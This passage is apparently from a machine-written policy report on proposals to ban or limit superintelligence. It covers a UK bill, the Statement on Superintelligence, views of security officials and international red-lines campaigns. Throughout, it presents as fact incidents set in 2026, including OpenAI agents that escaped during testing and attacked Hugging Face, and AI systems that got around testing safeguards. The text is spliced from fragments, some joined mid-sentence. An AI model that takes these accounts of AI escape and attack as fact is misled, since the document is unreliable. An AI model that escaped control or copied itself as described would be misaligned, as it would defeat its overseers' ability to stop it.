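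The work would be an offence only if a substantial part of it took place in Britain, so OpenAI could train a model in Texas without committing one. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, might be covered even if its chips were abroad, because the draft counts organisational steps as well as computation. The company could respond by moving staff abroad, which is one reason the bill's supporters also want an international agreement.

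The draft has some mistakes that a committee of MPs could easily fix. It attaches the penalty for ignoring the precautions to the wrong subsection. The act would also take effect three months after royal assent, the final step in making a law, but the home secretary would have six months to create a scheme protecting companies that report accidental breaches. During the gap, a company that discovered it had made a dangerous model by accident might have good reason not to report it.

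### The duty to seek a worldwide ban

The bill would require the home secretary to seek an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors. The agreement should include inspections and ways to induce other countries to join. The government would also have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting at least every six months and report to Parliament every year, setting out its negotiating aims in the first report.

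No statute can make other countries sign a treaty, but MPs and courts could check whether the meetings had taken place and the reports had appeared. This duty is therefore more concrete than the US bill's declaration that a worldwide ban is national policy. Giving it to the home secretary, who is responsible for policing and domestic security, is odd because the foreign secretary normally leads diplomacy.

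Miotti thinks that domestic and international bans must go together. He rejects the "pacing" that AI company chiefs have endorsed, because a slower route would still lead to superintelligence. His argument is weaker if safety research could catch up during the extra time, since slowing down would then also reduce the risk.

### How private members' bills fail

The government controls most of the Commons timetable, but the House normally reserves 13 Fridays in each session for private members' bills. At the start of a session, a ballot gives 20 MPs priority on those days. Others can use the Ten Minute Rule, as Sobel did, to make a ten-minute speech for a new law. This counts as the bill's first reading. The second reading, when MPs debate the bill's principles and can vote on them, is much harder to get.

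On Fridays, MPs debate the bills in order from 9.30 am to 2.30 pm. Opponents can use up the time with long speeches, and forcing an end to a debate requires at least 100 MPs to vote in favour. After 2.30 the clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can block any of them by shouting "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) reproduces the official record of an afternoon when bill after bill was blocked this way. The record attributes the objections only to "Hon. Members", so voters cannot see who made them. The objector is often a government whip, one of the MPs who manage party votes.

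If a bill meets an objection, its MP can name another Friday and try again. The Multi-Storey Car Parks (Safety) Bill met an objection on that afternoon in July 2025, and a bill with the same title was on the agenda 16 months later.

The bill's chance of becoming law depends heavily on how an MP introduces it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes it as "very rare" for private members' bills to become law, because Parliament has so little time for them. Ballot bills do better, and Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* listed 17 in the last session that had passed one House and reached the other, including one to allow assisted dying. But a ten-minute-rule bill has little chance without unanimous consent or government support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Access to Finance for Women in Business* (2025).

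A government can support a bill without agreeing with it. The Abortion Act 1967 began as a private member's bill, and the government stayed officially neutral but gave it extra time. Burnham could do the same for Sobel's bill, but that would let the Commons vote on a ban he opposes.

Sobel's bill was due to have its second reading on 13 November but did not have it that day. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) shows that the Commons sat and had 22 private members' bills on its agenda, but not Sobel's. The Conservative MP for Christchurch had 13 of the 22. The five hours available would have allowed an average of less than 14 minutes per bill.

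The agenda does not include a reason for the bill's absence. Sobel may have postponed the second reading to a later Friday, as many MPs do when they expect only an objection. The bill would still need government time or an unusually cooperative House to pass. Sobel has argued that it will "compel the government to reckon" with the threat, which it could do without passing.

### The letter, the amendments and the debates

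The government had declined to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers followed three days later. Its signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. They came from several parties and included Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative former minister Zac Goldsmith.

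The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's longer list of signatures, because its signatories asked Burnham to back this particular bill. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to build a "coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The letter had more than 70 signatories, only about one in 20 members of Parliament.

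Ministers also rejected a weaker measure, the emergency shutdown power that Sobel and some peers wanted to add to the cyber security bill. Arguing for it, Sobel said that superintelligent AI beyond human control could cause harm that would "rival a nuclear strike". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that a kill switch can work only if countries agree when and how to use it. That argument has the same weakness as the Cabinet Office's objection, since Britain needs no treaty to shut down a data centre on its own soil.

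In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and new oversight set out in law, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). The committee's report challenges the government's claim that existing regulators can handle AI at the point of use, but its subject is human rights and it is not an endorsement of a superintelligence ban. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, wrote to Burnham and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, asking for the United Nations to intervene against unsafe development of superintelligence. He argued that governments should step in whether or not the companies' warnings were sincere.

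The government had its own legislation in mind. On 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed its breach, a minister told the Lords that a "regulation for growth Bill" would help Britain seize AI's opportunities, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A bill with that aim is unlikely to include a power to stop AI development.

MPs also debated the subject without a bill. In December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs cannot vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025)). Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru led further Commons debates in October and November 2026. Such debates make a minister state the government's position publicly but cannot oblige the government to legislate.

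### Burnham's statement of 30 November

Burnham changed the government's tone when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of Commons committee chairs. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that humans must "always retain control over AI systems" and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He met some of the demands legislators had made over the previous year, but only one in full.

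| Demand | Who made it | Burnham's response |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI a priority of the G20 presidency | The September letter | Accepted: AI will be at the top of the agenda |
| An international ban on superintelligence | Sobel's bill and the September letter | Partly met: he wants a "Manchester Compact" on four guardrails, which do not include a ban |
| A ban in Britain | Sobel's bill and the September letter | No commitment |
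| A power to shut down AI systems in an emergency | Amendments to the cyber security bill | No commitment |
| A comprehensive AI law | The Joint Committee on Human Rights | No commitment |

The letter may have contributed to the G20 commitment. Eleven days after the date of the letter, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Burnham's pledge to use the presidency to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. But hosting the G20 gave any prime minister an obvious opportunity, and the summer's incidents gave Burnham a reason to take it.

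The first guardrail is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Applied strictly, this would rule out any system that met Sobel's definition, because people could not stop a system able to defeat the army and the police. Burnham described recursive self-improvement as the tipping point, and Sobel's bill would criminalise much of the work leading to it. To address this, Burnham wants the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but they can refuse both without penalty.

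He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel and the peers had tried to amend. It will bring data centres under cyber security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government will propose its own amendment, which commits it to review whether the rules should also cover government services. The recent budget also added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. These measures should make Britain harder to attack, but they do not limit what developers can build.

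The Manchester summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, IBTimes UK reported, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. G20 leaders issue statements by consensus, so the United States could block the compact, and Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails. Even if every member agreed, the compact would be a political promise until governments wrote it into their own laws, which Burnham could do in Britain without the G20's agreement.

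## Retired military and security officials against a race to superintelligence

Some retired American officials who spent their careers on contests with other countries don't want the United States to race towards superintelligence, though Donald Trump regards AI as a contest it has to win. Two of the best known, Admiral Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released on 22 October 2025. FLI is a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Its president, Max Tegmark, spoke at Sanders's Senate briefing.

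### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement's signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. They also want "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifts the prohibition. More than 700 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released it, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. FLI's list of open letters has since shown 134,015 beside the Statement, apparently the number of signatures.

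Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking American officer, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Rice was Obama's national security adviser. FLI's press release quotes a dozen signatories but neither of them, and *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), a launch-day report, doesn't quote them either. Their signatures show that they supported the prohibition, but not whether they were thinking of runaway AI, a war with China or something else.

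FLI's definition of superintelligence is stricter than the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. FLI's release, republished in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks", while the bill doesn't specify which humans to compare a model with. But the Statement's preamble, reproduced in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A model that beat every living person in 30 fields out of 50 would be superintelligent under the release but not under the preamble.

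It is also unclear who would decide that the conditions had been met. Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His distinction is fair, since the Sanders and Casar ban has no such conditions. But scientists who cannot agree on whether superintelligence is possible may never agree that it is safe, in which case the prohibition could be permanent in practice.

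The condition about public support is easier to measure, but public support is also easier to lose. FLI released a poll with the Statement, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while another 34% would accept it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Tegmark's summary, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", overstates the result. He appears to have subtracted the 5% who supported unregulated development, but people who want regulation may still want the United States to develop superintelligence first.

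Opinion may also depend on what other countries are doing. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53% did when asked to suppose that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). These results concern weapons, but a credible report of a Chinese superintelligence project could produce "public buy-in" without making the technology any safer.

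### A system that no state controls

Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council under Obama, explained why he signed the Statement by calling artificial general intelligence "a common challenge for all of humanity". He wrote that developers must not unleash it until they know that it "cannot escape human control". Read literally, that condition would let a company build such a system and keep it in the laboratory, which the Statement would not allow.

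Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who also signed, makes the argument at greater length in a speech (Beall, in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*). He says the United States is in two races. One is the competition with China for economic and military supremacy, which he wants the country to win. The other is a race towards superintelligence, which he thinks no country can win, because nobody knows how to build advanced systems "that we can reliably steer". He argues that a government that built one would not gain its power. Once such a system escapes, he says, "no army can defeat it", and it would be as dangerous to its makers as to their rivals.

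The argument against a race depends on the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence. If a country could, superintelligence might give it a decisive advantage. The country that is behind has a reason to want a prohibition whether or not its rival could keep control, since the rival's superintelligence would threaten it either way, but the country that is ahead has that reason only if it doubts that it could keep control itself. This may be why the argument has made so little progress in Washington.

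National security practitioners disagree widely about how likely AI is to operate outside human control. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them, 87% of whom had worked or still worked for the US government. FLI paid for the survey, which closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its breach. The median respondent saw a 33% chance of this happening within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. According to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a co-author said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, but the median respondent thought it twice as likely not to happen.

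Respondents were less worried about the worst outcomes. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the risk of extinction below 1%. Many therefore think people could lose control of an AI system and survive, as Hugging Face did. Beall would answer that he means a far more capable system.

The views of retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, are closer to those of the survey's respondents than to Beall's. Commenting on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, he doubted that AI is on course to cause human extinction but conceded that this may be "a failure of imagination on my part". He stopped short of endorsing the book's proposals for global guardrails, but said they "deserve serious consideration"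 (Marcus, in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*). In a foreword to the survey, he and a co-author advise AI companies to build up the capacity to test models, inside and outside government, instead of putting more resources into the race.

### The temptation to attack first

Beall also fears a war before anyone builds superintelligence. If a government believes that the first country to build it will have a permanent advantage, and that a rival is about to do so, waiting looks more dangerous than attacking. He warns that an attack might involve bombing data centres, sabotaging training runs, assassinating leading scientists, or fighting over the Taiwanese factories that make advanced chips. He says that people in war colleges and Silicon Valley already discuss some of these ideas, which he considers irresponsible.

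In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt (who used to run Google) and Wang (2025) also warn that destabilising advances in AI could make war between great powers more likely. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, they think a state that openly sought a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage by its rivals, possibly including attacks on data centres.

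The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States did not attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s, even though it had the only atomic bombs. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons now, so an attack on either one's data centres could start a far worse war than the one it was meant to prevent. Fear of sabotage might also discourage an open bid for a monopoly. Neither kind of caution would help much if a government misjudged how close its rival was to superintelligence, and laboratory progress is much harder to observe than a missile test.

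One of Beall's remedies could make the problem worse. He wants the United States to speed up Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, and prepare for raids and hypersonic strikes. American officials might see this as prudent protection for their laboratories, but Chinese officials might think the United States is preparing to finish the race while protected from attack.

Existing AI can also cause a crisis. In spring 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified it as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. An analyst had apparently used a chatbot to write the report. In the survey, 62% of respondents ranked the possibility that AI would speed up decisions beyond human command among their top three military risks. The survey also found that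 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while only 7% expected it to lower that risk.

The ship incident is a poor argument for a superintelligence ban, because a rule against using general chatbots for such reports would have helped and a ban on future systems would not. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complains that the technology industry is too busy with "imaginary doomsday scenarios" to notice a real one. His complaint is reasonable, but governments can restrict both military chatbots and superintelligence. The incident does support one part of Beall's case, since it shows how a false belief about a rival's weapons can bring two nuclear powers close to a confrontation.

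### Whether rivals could check an agreement

Beall concludes that the United States probably needs "a grand bargain with the Chinese", including a treaty on artificial general intelligence, and that Trump may be uniquely placed to negotiate it. The treaty would bind governments before a superintelligence existed, so it is consistent with his warning that no treaty could bind such a system.

The usual objection is that a pause would hand China the lead. Some experts reply that both countries could accept limits and check each other's compliance, as they have with nuclear weapons, according to Fortune (2026). Beall himself says the main difficulty is that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radioactive traces, while advanced AI needs chips, electricity and expertise, which dozens of sites around the world already have. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared data centre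 but would also have to find out whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 operations and a government cheated at a secret site with 10,000 of the chips described earlier. At a third of their peak rate, the chips would take 347 days to reach the cap, ten times as long as the 100,000-chip cluster. The site would draw perhaps 10 to 15 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres, so satellites might not pick it out. But some developers passed 10^26 operations in 2025, so the cheating government would have spent most of a year reaching a scale others had reached openly. Verification could miss some violations and still be useful, but it would have to make a dangerous violation slow enough, or large enough, for someone to notice. Better training methods would make that harder every year.

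Of the 111 survey respondents, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons and 10% opposed it. But respondents had less confidence in international coordination than in any other safeguard against catastrophic risk, and some supporters worried about enforcement. A weapons agreement would be narrower than a superintelligence ban, which would also apply to civilian laboratories.

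### Former officials who want to stay ahead

Other retired officials believe the greater danger is falling behind. Robert Dees, a retired major general, argues in *A retired general's warning* (2026) that America cannot fight the AI arms race on technology it does not control. He is concerned with American control of the technology, while Wolfsthal is concerned with human control. These goals can conflict, because a country that hurries to secure its own supply of advanced AI has less time to make sure it is safe.

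Former Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work made a humanitarian case for military AI in 2021. He cited an analysis that found misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties it examined from US operations in Afghanistan. A system that recognised targets better than soldiers could prevent many such casualties, and a country that refused to build one would be choosing to keep making the same mistakes.

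This is a strong argument for better target recognition, but better target recognition does not require superintelligence. A system could identify vehicles more accurately than any soldier and be useless at everything else. The Statement would allow such a system, and FLI promotes controllable AI tools of this kind. The case for staying ahead is harder to answer when it concerns general-purpose models, because military analysts already use them and the next generation will probably be more useful. The Cipher Brief has published an argument that the fastest military, not the best model, will decide the AI race. If so, a limit on the most advanced models would harm the armed forces less than opponents of the limit fear. A survey respondent similarly predicted that the military that learned fastest would beat its rivals "even if the AI itself is slightly worse". Someone who expects China to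 build superintelligence could reply that the gap would be large.

Only 10% of respondents wanted developers to prioritise AI that was both highly autonomous and general-purpose, the combination closest to superintelligence. On the broader choice between speed and safety, 32% favoured safety, 29% favoured speed and 38% wanted a balance.

Current officials mostly stress speed. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September that the United States cannot lose the AI race, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như “vũ khí hạt nhân”* reported that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons in June and said the country had to move quickly because its adversaries were. Beall cites nuclear weapons as a reason to negotiate, but Ratcliffe's conclusion also has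 a precedent, since the superpowers built their arsenals before agreeing to limit them.

Some former advisers want the United States to develop AI both quickly and safely. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, and a co-author from the other party wrote in the *New York Times* in May that the United States was competing with authoritarian powers for control of AI's future. They added that the country lacked "a strong plan to protect the nation from A.I.'s profound dangers" (quoted in Currier, 2026).

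### What a signature changes

Mullen's signature makes it harder to dismiss the Statement as the work of people who don't understand hostile powers. He also served presidents of both parties, whereas Rice's name alone might have made the Statement look like a Democratic project. O'Brien describes the signatures of Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as part of an effort to appeal to Trump's movement. But Mullen left office in 2011, long before today's models existed. His experience doesn't qualify him to judge whether engineers can control a superintelligence, though it does qualify him to judge how governments behave under threat.

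FLI wanted the Statement to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Serving officials who privately favour limits may say nothing because they assume their colleagues disagree, and a list of respected names could correct that assumption. Tegmark hopes to stigmatise the race until "the U.S. government just steps in". FLI's 2023 pause letter also had famous signatories, but no major AI company paused.

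Unlike the Statement, the survey let serving officials answer anonymously. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* that nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked for the Defense Department. Shanahan's foreword states that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but only 56 of the 111 gave usable answers to both questions. The majority is 61% of those 56, or about 34 people, which is less than a third of all respondents. About 25 of the 34 put the risk clearly above their own limit, and the rest chose the same range for both.

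There is little evidence that any of these signatures changed a bill or a serving official's mind. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI shortly before FLI published the Statement. Eleven months after its publication, Trump told a reporter that "Whoever wins AI wins". The Sanders and Casar bill came after the Statement but does not include the Statement's conditions for lifting the ban. In arguing for the bill, its sponsors mainly cited the summer's incidents and the companies' own warnings.

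In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In a survey published in September, 96% of respondents held a closely matching view. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect several recent bills on military AI to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who worked for the CIA and the Pentagon before entering Congress, introduced one of them, the AI Guardrails Act, in March. Her bill would restrict how the Pentagon uses AI, but not what models companies can train.

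## Former heads of state and diplomats calling for international red lines

A month before Mullen and Rice signed the Statement on Superintelligence, another group of former officials signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urges governments to reach an international agreement, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that every country would forbid. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting marking the organisation's 80th anniversary. According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people had signed, including nine former heads of state or ministers. The campaign now reports more than 300 signatories, including 11 former heads of state or ministers.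 Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

### Limits on uses and on behaviours

The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves the red lines unspecified because its position is that scientists and diplomats should negotiate them. A former president who signs therefore supports the idea of limits but no particular limit. The campaign's website gives examples, divided into AI uses and AI behaviours.

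Bans on uses restrict what people do with AI. The examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, carrying out mass surveillance, and passing off an AI system as a person. Bans on behaviours restrict what a system can do, whoever uses it. The examples cover systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or cannot be shut down once people lose control of them. Another example is a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure.

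*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, uses surveillance to explain the difference between banning a use of AI and banning an AI behaviour. A ban on the use would prohibit a police force from tracking everyone in a public square, even if its software could do so. A ban on the behaviour would require developers to build systems that refuse to do this for anyone. The second ban is harder to evade, but it would also block some legitimate uses, such as a family asking the system to search street cameras for a missing child.

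Only the bans on behaviours would limit how companies develop frontier models, and even these would allow a company to let its models improve themselves as long as a person authorised it. Sobel's ban on automated AI research has the same loophole.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 probably did not clearly cross any of the campaign's example red lines. OpenAI's agents could hack, but few people would call Hugging Face critical infrastructure. OpenAI had not meant to release the agents, although an escape is arguably the most uncontrolled release possible. The company could also stop the agents on its own computers once it knew what they were doing. Diplomats who wanted a treaty to cover the attack would have to draft a stricter line than any of these.

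### The path to a treaty

The campaign proposed that a new UN scientific panel start by identifying clear, verifiable red lines. Governments could endorse a first set at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and consult on them at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would consider a resolution inviting treaty negotiations, or a group of willing countries would launch them with a ministerial statement. The treaty would need a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

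The call asks governments to have enforceable limits by December 2026. Under this plan, they would only have been starting to negotiate a treaty that month, even if every step had gone well. Armangau (2025), in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*, reported the more modest goal, a resolution that "could be initiated" by the end of 2026.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the treaties the campaign cites, suggests how ambitious the call's deadline was. A working group in Geneva took up the ban in 1980, negotiators finished the text in 1992, and the treaty entered into force in 1997. Governments can agree on a short political declaration much faster, but negotiating inspections and penalties takes most of the time.

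### The former leaders, ministers and diplomats

Four of the best-known signatories have led a country or its government: Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Francisco Sagasti of Peru and Enrico Letta of Italy. Robinson was also the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights until 2002 (Armangau wrongly gives this as her current post). Santos negotiated the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, under which UN monitors checked that fighters had handed over their weapons. The signatories also include former ministers such as Yanis Varoufakis, Greece's finance minister, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister.

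The campaign's materials quote none of these six, so readers can only guess at their reasons from their careers. Besides signing, Robinson and Santos belong to The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded and Santos now chairs. In September 2026 The Elders co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that November, according to the Future of Life Institute, another co-sponsor. Autonomous weapons have the longest diplomatic history of the campaign's examples. Governments have discussed them at the UN since 2014, in a forum that works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

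Ahmet Üzümcü, a Turkish diplomat, has the most relevant experience. From 2010 to 2018 he led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons ban and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013. The comparison between AI and chemical weapons comes mostly from the campaign. His own published comment on the call is a single sentence about humanity's "vital common interest" in preventing irreversible damage, and it does not mention chemical weapons. At a student conference in January 2025, eight months before the call, he drew lessons from 30 years of chemical weapons control and worried about how well the world was containing nuclear and biological weapons, according to Cziganyik in *The future of containing weapons of mass destruction*.

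Csaba Kőrösi, a Hungarian diplomat and former president of the UN General Assembly, argues that people will meet an intelligence higher than their own within a few years and are "far from being prepared for it". The campaign for red lines hoped to use the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. A majority there could pass a resolution on red lines over American objections, but it would not be binding.

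### Members of the European Parliament

Serving politicians have signed too, including Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green. Both are members of the European Parliament who worked on the EU's AI Act, Benifei as one of its two lead negotiators. The Act is evidence that legislators can turn red lines into law. It bans social scoring and AI that manipulates people subliminally, among other practices. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

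The Act's bans apply to uses of AI. For the most capable models, it relies on duties to assess and reduce risk. Benifei and Lagodinsky have therefore already won much of the first half of the campaign's list in the EU, but little of the second. They cannot open treaty talks themselves, because the European Commission proposes negotiations, national governments authorise them, and Parliament votes on the result.

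### What governments agreed in 2026

The summit in India does not appear to have produced the first set of red lines. The campaign's own account mentions a workshop in Delhi during the summit but no endorsement by governments. The UN panel published its first thematic brief in September, and *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) quotes its warning that safeguards are "unravelling". The warning supports the campaign's case for red lines but does not define any.

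On 21 September 2026, a year after the campaign's launch, two serving leaders, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, Lawrence Wong of Singapore and Ursula von der Leyen, head of the European Commission. The 21 signatories other than von der Leyen represented 20 countries, as two were Finnish.

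The statement cites AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. It calls on companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

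The statement's thresholds are not red lines, because crossing one leads only to a meeting. The testing is also less mandatory than it sounds, since the statement asks companies to include it in their own protocols and does not commit any government to require it by law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that the statement does not explicitly suggest slowing down.

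Anthony Albanese, one of the signatories, went further than the statement. His office had learned about the Medicare break-in two days before the statement appeared, and seven weeks later he announced his plan for an Australian regulator. The break-in was a stronger reason for the plan than his signature, but the signature may make it harder for him to weaken the plan.

Emmanuel Macron had not signed the September statement, but on 9 November he hosted a meeting that produced another text, the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, four months after one company's agents attacked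 the other.

The most useful commitment in the Paris Call is developers' promise to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". It would cover the kind of testing in which the July attack began, unlike the September statement's request for tests before deployment. The countries also agreed to work on common evaluation methods and confidential channels for whistleblowers. The Élysée's copy, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the matters that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy does not.

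| | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 September 2025 | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Signatories | Former leaders, scientists, organisations | 22 serving leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Leaders of nine countries, nine companies |
| Dangerous abilities | A treaty would prohibit them | States would meet to discuss them | Developers would be able to shut models down |
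| Verification | Independent international body | Explore creating an institution | Outside evaluators, "where appropriate" |
| Penalties | Severe, under national law | None | None |

CeSIA, which helps run the Red Lines campaign, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. Stanciuc noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the call sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement, as reported in *International security of the AI* (2026).

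By early December there was no public sign of the General Assembly resolution or the ministerial statement launching negotiations. Governments could still produce one of these before 31 December, but not an agreement with enforcement, so the campaign has missed its deadline by a wide margin. Governments did move towards its goal, since 20 countries now support exploring an institution that could verify compliance. But the September statement gives the summer's incidents as the reason for acting, and the Paris Call cites that statement, not the Red Lines campaign. The incidents probably did more than the former leaders to change governments' minds.

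Britain will try again with its Manchester Compact in November 2027.

### Whether the lines are clear enough

One objection to red lines is that nobody can define them exactly. The OECD article acknowledges this difficulty, using the example of an AI system that seeks power. A system that requests more computing resources might be seeking power, or it might only need them to finish its work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar problem, because many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses. It lists three classes of controlled chemicals and sets quantity thresholds for them. Factories use phosgene, a First World War gas, to make plastics, and a plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of it a year must declare this. The treaty also covers toxic chemicals that are not on the lists. As *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* explains, chlorine is unlisted, but using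 it to harm people is still forbidden.

Judging by purpose works well for bans on uses, since an AI system that recognises faces can be legal in a passport office and illegal in mass surveillance. Judging by purpose works badly for bans on behaviours, because the developer of a system that copies itself may have had no bad purpose, just as OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone.

For red lines on AI behaviours, the OECD article proposes marking what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. In the case of self-replication, a system that saves a backup on its developer's computers when told to is clearly acceptable, and one that secretly copies itself to a stranger's server is clearly unacceptable. Negotiators would have to decide on grey-area cases, such as a system that starts 50 extra copies of itself in a cloud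 account its user provided. This is ordinary legal work, so the objection that such lines are hard to define is weak for self-replication, but it is much stronger for power-seeking or "superhuman persuasion".

### Whether anyone could verify compliance

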